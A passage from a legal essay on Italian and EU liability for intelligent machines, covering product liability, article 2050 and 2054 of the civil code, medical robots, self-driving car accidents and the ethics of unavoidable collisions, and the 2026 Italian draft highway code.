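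Ruffolo lists Procida Mirabelli di Lauro as a critic of article 2050 for calling it a rather disappointing text. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro is objecting to the drafting, which wavers between fault and strict liability. He thinks the article suits dangerous intelligent machines much better than product liability does. A more serious objection concerns the word "dangerous". In 2022 Ruffolo argued that the EU's proposed AI Act, by classing some systems as high-risk, would in effect recognise them as dangerous. But the Act, adopted in 2024, also classes software that sorts job applications as high-risk. The risk there is mainly to people's rights, so a judge could reasonably hesitate to treat such software as dangerous in the same sense as fireworks.

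### Using both rules at once

EU law partly determines whether a victim can invoke article 2050 against a producer. In 2002 the Court of Justice held that member states could not keep a general system of product liability different from the directive's, but it allowed claims on other grounds, such as fault or a warranty against hidden defects. Ruffolo reads these grounds as examples and argues that article 2050 also rests on a different ground from the directive's, because it concerns danger and applies even to products without defects. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro agrees.

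Two of Ruffolo's own positions make this argument harder to defend. He reads article 2050 as liability without fault, so he cannot simply bring it under the Court's example of fault. And if production is dangerous because it yields many undiscoverable defects, the danger is no longer clearly distinct from the defects. The argument is easier to defend for products that are dangerous even when they work properly.

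Both authors reply that the opposite view leads to an absurd result, as an example shows. A delivery robot learns to cut across a courtyard, where it crushes a resident's €300 bicycle and a trader's €5,000 packing machine. Both owners sue the producer and, in this example, can prove a defect.

| Rule | Bicycle, €300 | Packing machine, €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive and Consumer Code | Nothing, because only property damage above €387 counts | Nothing, because people do not normally use such machines privately |
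| Article 2050 | €300, if production is dangerous and the producer cannot prove suitable precautions | €5,000, on the same conditions |
| Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | €300, because there is no minimum | Nothing, if the trader uses it only for work |

In 2009 the Court of Justice confirmed that national law may compensate damage to professional property, since the 1985 directive does not cover it. The trader can therefore try a claim under article 2050. If product liability barred everyone else from doing so, the law would protect a business better than a consumer. The bicycle is too cheap to show this, because the Court had said in 2002 that victims of minor damage must rely on ordinary national law. But if the bicycle were worth €3,000, the resident would get €2,613 under the Consumer Code, or nothing if the producer successfully pleaded development risk, while the trader could still claim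 the full €5,000 under article 2050.

The 2024 directive keeps the distinction between private and professional property, although it now covers property that people use for both purposes. It also preserves national claims on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. This supports Ruffolo's general argument for using both rules, but his argument from undiscoverable defects is still open to objection.

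### Medicine

The headings of Ruffolo's third chapter in the 2017 volume show only its subjects, so this account of his reasoning on medical liability draws on the later essay. Italian courts have traditionally not regarded medical treatment as a dangerous activity, but they made an exception for transfusions and blood products during the HIV epidemic. Ruffolo expects them to treat robotic surgery and automated diagnosis as dangerous activities too.

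Donated blood fits Ruffolo's theory well, because before reliable tests existed, doctors could know that it carried a risk of infection but not which bag was infected. Robotic surgery is a less clear case, because a robot may make an operation safer overall. Ruffolo replies that a technology can reduce the total number of accidents and still create new dangers in particular situations. He also describes the surgeon and the robot as a single hybrid operator, which makes it difficult to separate a slip of the surgeon's hand from a fault in the machine.

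The idea of a defect is of limited use for diagnostic systems. Suppose a system misses two tumours in every hundred and radiologists miss five. A patient whose tumour the system missed has suffered from an error, but a product that outperforms doctors may well offer all the safety that people can legitimately expect. Under Article 2050, it would be more useful to ask whether the hospital or producer should have arranged a second reading by a human. That would be harder to answer if the machine gives a reliable answer without reasons, as Ruffolo notes of radiology.

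The patient may not need to sue the producer. In 2011 the Court of Justice allowed France to hold a hospital liable without fault after a defective heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. It reasoned that a hospital that uses a product to provide a service is not its producer. For medical robots, Procida Mirabelli di Lauro favours near-absolute liability backed by insurance. That would serve patients better than liability for the algorithm, which would then matter mainly to a hospital or insurer seeking to recover what it paid.

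### Time limits and shared costs

Ruffolo devotes two pages of his 2017 chapter to limitation periods and the *"fiscalizzazione"* of risk, roughly the idea that society spreads the cost as it would a tax. Under the Consumer Code, a victim has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the producer's identity. The right also expires ten years after the product went into circulation. If a robot learns its dangerous shortcut in its eleventh year in circulation, the driver has no product liability claim. An ordinary tort claim, including one under article 2050, has a five-year limit but no cut-off based on the product's age.

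Only the later proposals for spreading the cost are known in any detail. Writing about cars in 2022, Ruffolo suggested insurance that would pay victims something even if nobody was liable, or a fund that certain producers would finance through contributions or a tax-like levy. He hinted that the makers of less automated products might pay. A levy of €40 on each of 10,000 robots would raise €400,000, enough to compensate the injured driver in the warehouse. But unless the rate varied with each producer's accident record, careful and careless producers would pay the same, which would weaken the incentive to build safer machines.

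### The law in 2026

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 settles several of these disputes for new products. Software now counts as a product. An Italian consumer association welcomed this change and compensation for lost data, according to Help Consumatori's *Codici* (2026). Components may be intangible, so a firm that supplies a defective learning module can be directly liable to victims. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

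This is close to Ruffolo's view that missing limits are a defect, and the combination of common liability rules with the separate AI Act resembles Amidei's double track. These similarities do not show that the book influenced anyone in Brussels, where a review of the old directive was already under way in 2017. The new directive also does not adopt algorithm liability in full. Its preamble excludes information and mere source code from the definition of a product, so the mathematician with the journal article is not liable under the directive. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt.

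The directive's rules on proof are closer to Procida Mirabelli di Lauro's position. Courts can order producers to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Producers keep the development risk defence, though member states may remove it for certain products. The ten-year cut-off also remains, extended to twenty-five years for injuries that are slow to appear, but the preamble allows the period to restart if continuous learning substantially modifies the product.

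Italy has left transposition late. The implementing decree was on the Council of Ministers' agenda for 4 August 2026, according to Radiocor's *Consiglio ministri*. Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026) shows that the Justice Committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing consumer representatives, lawyers and professors about the draft on 16 September, less than three months before the 9 December deadline. If a state misses the deadline, victims cannot simply invoke a directive against a private company, although judges must interpret national law in line with it as far as possible.

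The EU has abandoned a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 to help victims who sue on the basis of fault. It would have introduced rules on disclosure and a presumption of causation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

Italy has meanwhile passed its own law on artificial intelligence, Law 132/2025, which instructs the government to protect victims in civil cases, including through rules on the burden of proof. On 10 June 2026 ministers gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees, and Briotti (2026), in *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*, lists civil and criminal liability among their subjects. According to NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale*, the drafts were before parliamentary committees in July and would let victims claim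 directly from the liable party's insurer. They would not make insurance compulsory, so this right would not help victims of uninsured companies.

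## Self-driving cars

Anyone who puts a car on an Italian road must insure it, whereas a company can use a robot without insurance. Cars also have their own article in the civil code, article 2054, whose drafters had human drivers in mind. In his second 2017 chapter, Ruffolo uses the self-driving car as a "case study" of whether existing law can cope with intelligent machines, and in one heading he asks whether the questions it raises are really so new. In the 2022 essay he answers that they are not. He thinks article 2054 and product liability are enough, sometimes together with the rules on custody and dangerous activities.

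### The carter and the driver

SAE International, an American engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
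| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a human could | Nothing |

Ruffolo divides the cars more simply, into self-driving and driverless. In a self-driving car, a human can still intervene to correct the machine. A driverless car, which he equates with level 5 in 2022, has no steering wheel or pedals. The 2017 heading on the traditional liabilities of maker, owner and driver covers cars that are self-driving "but not yet driverless". The later essay extends the argument to level 5, so he may have broadened his claim for the existing rules.

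Ruffolo argues that humans have had full control of their vehicles for only about a century. Before that, a carter held the reins loosely while the horse followed the road, avoided obstacles and sometimes found its own way home. Ruffolo compares the carter to the driver of a level 2 or 3 car. The carter was liable both for reckless driving and for a horse that bolted, and he argues that the modern driver should likewise be liable for a car that fails to detect a red light. The comparison may have been added after 2017, since no heading in the 2017 volume mentions horses and one of the accidents cited in the later version, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, happened in March 2018.

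The comparison with a horse-drawn cart shows that a person can be liable for a vehicle that partly steers itself. It is less helpful for deciding who should ultimately pay, because a horse has no manufacturer and the carter was the only sensible defendant. A software error also affects every car running the same version, unlike a horse's bad habits, which affected only the cart it pulled.

### A pedestrian outside the crossing

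Suppose a woman borrows her brother's level 3 car. On a straight road, she lets it drive while she reads a message. A man crosses the road fifty metres from the nearest zebra crossing. The software recognises him late, and the car signals her to take over one second before it hits him. His injuries are valued at €300,000.

Article 2054 has four paragraphs and applies to vehicles that do not run on rails. Under the first, the driver must pay for harm the vehicle does to people or property unless she proves she did everything possible to avoid it. Stefano Pollastrelli, who wrote the chapter on driverless cars in Calzolaio's *La decisione nel prisma dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2020), explains that courts also accept proof of someone else's carelessness or of an unavoidable and unforeseeable outside cause. Where the man chose to cross will probably not excuse the driver, since people often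 cross where they shouldn't, but a judge may reduce his compensation for it.

Much then depends on whether the driver was at fault for reading a message. Ruffolo quotes the Austrian lawyer Ernst Karner's view that more autonomous systems demand less care from their users, and only partly agrees. He thinks levels 2 and 3 require constant attention, which may be harder to maintain than in ordinary driving because it is easier to drift off. He is right about level 2, but at level 3 the driver is supposed to be able to look away until the car alerts her to take over, and a duty to watch the road constantly would remove most of the benefit. Since 2017, German law has expressly allowed drivers to turn their attention from the traffic if they stay ready to take over. An Italian judge can only ask whether the driver did "everything possible" to avoid the damage, and a driver with one second's warning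 can do little.

The software might also counteract the driver's correction. Ruffolo recalls the Boeing that crashed in Indonesia in 2018 after its automatic systems had counteracted the pilots' commands. He contrasts it with an earlier crash in which a Lufthansa group pilot deliberately flew his passengers into a mountain. Many people then asked why the computer had not stopped him. A car maker has to choose which of these dangers to accept. If the software blocked a swerve that would have saved the man, the driver would have a good defence under the first paragraph.

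The second paragraph would matter only if the car had hit another vehicle. It creates a presumption that both drivers contributed equally to the damage, which courts apply when they cannot establish each driver's actual share.

The third paragraph makes the brother, as the car's owner, jointly liable with his sister. (Someone who has a life interest in the car or is buying it in instalments takes the owner's place, as does someone leasing it, under the highway code.) The brother could escape liability by proving that the car was on the road against his will, but he lent it willingly. Pollastrelli notes that an owner's being unaware of the trip is not enough.

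Under the fourth paragraph, all these people are liable "in any case" for harm that results from faults of construction or maintenance. This rule, which Ruffolo mistakenly cites in 2022 as the second paragraph, is central to his argument because the driver's care is no defence. If the late recognition counts as a construction fault, the woman and her brother must pay even if she reacted perfectly. A bad software update would probably fall under the rule too, as faulty construction or maintenance.

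Many writers expect liability to move from drivers to manufacturers as cars become more autonomous. The German lawyer Gerhard Wagner, whom Ruffolo quotes, says that the user turns from a driver into a passenger. Ruffolo replies that this is only partly true in Italy, where the fourth paragraph of Article 2054 of the Civil Code makes a car's driver and owner liable for damage caused by defects in its construction. This liability is stricter than the manufacturer's, because it also covers damage to business property and allows no development risk defence. If the manufacturer escapes liability through that defence, the driver and owner still have to pay, even if they know nothing about software.

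Pollastrelli sees the same rule as evidence that article 2054 is outdated. It burdens people who have no influence over how the car is built, and he thinks Parliament should have adapted it when product liability law was introduced. Manufacturers and dealers now do most of the maintenance too. With a fully automated car, the owner would be the only one of these defendants left and could no longer defend himself by showing that someone drove carefully.

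He has a point about fairness, but the old rule helps victims. Compulsory motor insurance covers liability under article 2054, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. Because the article's fourth paragraph covers construction defects, the victim doesn't have to wait for experts to decide whether the driver or the software was to blame. The insurer can dispute that with the manufacturer afterwards.

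### The manufacturer and the network

The man can also sue the manufacturer under product liability rules. A car that recognises people reliably only at crossings is arguably less safe than the public may expect. Pollastrelli describes two older cases, about a Nissan whose brakes locked its wheels and an Aprilia motorcycle whose steering suddenly gave way. A Rome court blamed the producer even without full proof, because a mechanical or construction defect was very probably the cause. In 2004 the Court of Cassation confirmed that the strict liability of a driver or owner does not exclude the maker's. Late recognition is harder to prove than broken steering because there may be no broken part to examine, but the 2024 directive's disclosure rules should help.

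The network operator's liability is the least certain. Ruffolo gives it the last heading of his 2017 chapter, under "concurrent liabilities", but doesn't name a rule there. Pollastrelli lists causes of harm that can't be attributed to the manufacturer or the owner, including faulty communication between cars and "smart roads", which collect traffic data and send it to vehicles.

Suppose a roadside camera should have warned the car about the man but did not. Italian courts already treat road authorities as custodians, so the authority that controls the camera could be liable under article 2051 unless it proves a chance event. A telephone company that only carried the signal does not control what failed, so the man would normally have to prove the company's fault under article 2043, unless its service counts as a defective component of the car.

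### Safer cars and the people they endanger

Ruffolo's argument about cars is similar to his argument about robotic surgery. He says autonomous driving makes cars up to 90% safer but may put pedestrians outside the crossing in more danger. That safety figure is somewhat doubtful. Pollastrelli attributes 90% of accidents to human behaviour, but automation will not prevent all of those, and he lists new causes of accidents, such as software errors, satellite failures and hacking.

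Automated cars could reduce total deaths while putting some people in more danger. For example, if human drivers killed 800 people a year at crossings and 200 elsewhere on the road, and automated cars killed 200 at crossings and 260 elsewhere, total deaths would fall from 1,000 to 460, but people who cross elsewhere would be in more danger. Ruffolo uses this unevenness to argue that making such cars might count as a dangerous activity, although courts have traditionally not treated car production that way. He counts Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of accident law, and Enrico Al Mureden among those who would apply article 2050 to artificial intelligence, citing their 2021 book on driverless cars.

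The 2017 chapter has a section on economic analysis and a heading on "rationalising" the costs of liability. In 2022 Ruffolo recommended leaving the manufacturer's strict liability as it is, arguing that moving product risks onto owners or users would discourage people from buying self-driving cars.

Calabresi's best-known idea is that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If a software fault in 100,000 cars causes 50 accidents a year at €300,000 each, the total is €15 million a year, or €150 per car. Buyers will probably pay most of that either way, through the price of the car or insurance premiums. But only the manufacturer can correct the fault, and it has a much stronger reason to do so if it bears the cost of the accidents. A €2 million correction that prevented half of them would save €7.5 million a year.

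This is awkward for Ruffolo, because the fourth paragraph of article 2054 already puts product risks on owners. The rule makes economic sense if owners' insurers can recover the money from the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer successfully pleads development risk, the insurers recover nothing, and owners' premiums pay for defects that only the manufacturer might have found.

### The unavoidable collision

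In an unavoidable crash, a self-driving car's software may have to determine whether to protect the people in the road or those inside. According to Ruffolo, some earlier authors wanted the law to require programs that would save the most children and the most years of expected life. The German ethics commission on automated driving rejected such calculations, partly because they discriminate by age.

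Ruffolo thinks that as long as automated and ordinary cars share the roads, the program should do what the law can require of a human driver. He relies on necessity, the defence in article 54 of the Italian criminal code for someone who acts to save herself or others from a present danger of serious injury. She must not have deliberately caused the danger or been able to avoid it otherwise, and her response must be proportionate. Ruffolo concludes that a driver may save herself by running over careless pedestrians, or save them and die. Since the law cannot demand the "heroic" choice, he argues, a manufacturer may not impose it either, and a car programmed to sacrifice its occupants would be defective. He adds that a murderer could kill the occupants of such a car by stepping in front of it beside a ravine, perhaps holding two children, and waiting for it to swerve over the edge.

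In 2017 it was still an open question whether a robot pilot has the same priority of saving the occupants as a human driver, and whether the defence of necessity applies in the same way. Both questions appear in a heading in the volume. Ruffolo later cites that chapter on the subject and says that Calabresi and Al Mureden have since taken the same view.

The defence of necessity protects the driver only in part, because article 2045 of the civil code still entitles the person harmed to a fair indemnity set by the judge. Ruffolo also allows a human driver to sacrifice her passengers along with herself, which is harder to defend than sacrificing only her own life.

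In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" (*manopola etica*) that would let the user choose in advance between an ethical and a selfish program. Ruffolo accepts that this would solve some problems, but asks whether people may make such a choice about their own lives beforehand, as in a living will. Another difficulty is that the person in the car may not have chosen the setting. If a woman borrows her brother's car, he might have set the knob to "heroic" months earlier, and she might not know that it exists.

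His most important objection is that necessity may justify a decision made in the face of immediate danger, but perhaps not one programmed calmly in advance. He cites the German Constitutional Court, which in 2006 struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that the passengers' dignity ruled out authorising this in advance, even if they had only minutes to live. The analogy is imperfect, since that law authorised the state to kill, while the knob would let private people set priorities for their own cars.

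The objection also counts against Ruffolo's preference. A car that always protects its occupants follows a decision that an engineer made in advance, while in no danger. If necessity cannot cover programmed choices, it cannot cover that one. His position is easier to defend if the program has no rule about whom to save and makes the car brake hard and stay in its lane, as a competent driver would. The commercial problem would remain. In *Se il volante passa all’intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?* (Giornale di Brescia, 2026), Marco Tedoldi recalls studies in which people approved of cars that save the most lives but were less willing to buy one that might sacrifice them.

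### Must a human remain in command?

For article 2054 to apply to level 5 cars, Ruffolo needs a driver. He identifies this driver as the "human in command", whom he says the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires. Article 8 of the Convention does require every moving vehicle to have a driver. Losano (2019), in *Verso l'auto a guida autonoma in Italia*, explains that the drafters had never imagined a non-human driver, and that a 2016 amendment allowed only semi-automatic systems.

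A later amendment has made Ruffolo's claim about the Convention out of date. Since July 2022, under article 34 bis, a vehicle meets the requirement of a driver while it uses an automated system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. This applies only within the territory of the state that made the rules. A country can therefore allow cars with nobody in command once it has passed the necessary legislation.

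Other countries have changed their laws in different ways. Pollastrelli reports that a British act of 2018 makes the insurer pay for accidents that an automated car causes, or the owner if the car is uninsured, while in Germany the owner is liable even for software errors. Losano cites another Italian writer, Di Rosa, who distinguishes countries that pass special laws for automated cars from those that extend their existing ones. Di Rosa prefers special laws, so that lawyers don't have to improvise in dangerous situations, which is nearly the opposite of Ruffolo's advice.

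Losano points to a problem with technical approval. An authority can approve a mechanical car because every copy matches the design, but software keeps changing after the sale, so a self-driving car may no longer be quite the same as the one that was approved.

Italy has so far legislated mainly for tests. The transport ministry's decree of 28 February 2018 introduced permits for them. Losano notes that the decree requires at least four times the insurance cover of an ordinary vehicle of the same class. Testers also need the consent of the vehicle's manufacturer, a condition the Italian competition authority asked the government to change. According to il Giornale's *Guida autonoma, le nuove norme stradali in Italia* (2026), tests have continued for more than seven years with a separate authorisation for each vehicle.

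A new highway code would bring automated vehicles of levels 3 to 5 into Italian law for the first time. Radiocor's *Governo* (2026) reported that the Council of Ministers approved the draft on 13 October 2026. The draft would create a "controller", who must be able to intervene in an emergency and who, according to Tedoldi, would be responsible even while the car drives itself. The controller is close to Ruffolo's "human in command", except that the role comes from new legislation.

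Il Post's *Il governo non vuole che le auto a guida autonoma siano troppo autonome* (2026) reports that article 87 of the draft allows remote control but leaves the details to a later decree, and that someone must be on board until that decree is issued. The draft also treats a remote controller like an ordinary driver, which would prevent one person from supervising several cars. Under article 2054, an operator watching ten cars could hardly prove that they had done everything possible to avoid an accident in each.

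The draft bars road tests whose direct purpose is approval or production, although EU rules require road tests for approval. Niulinx, which grew out of a research group at Milan's Politecnico, wants to run shared cars that drive themselves to the customer at no more than 30 km/h. Its chief executive says the draft would make this unworkable.

The ministry replied in November that the code would not halt automated driving, according to Zazoom's *Codice della strada il chiarimento del Mit* (2026). Italy has provisionally approved Tesla's assisted driving ahead of an EU decision. Motorionline's *Guida autonoma* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to revise the rules to reach level 4. Parliamentary committees can still comment on the draft code, but their opinions are not binding. The government has until 13 March 2027 to adopt the final text.
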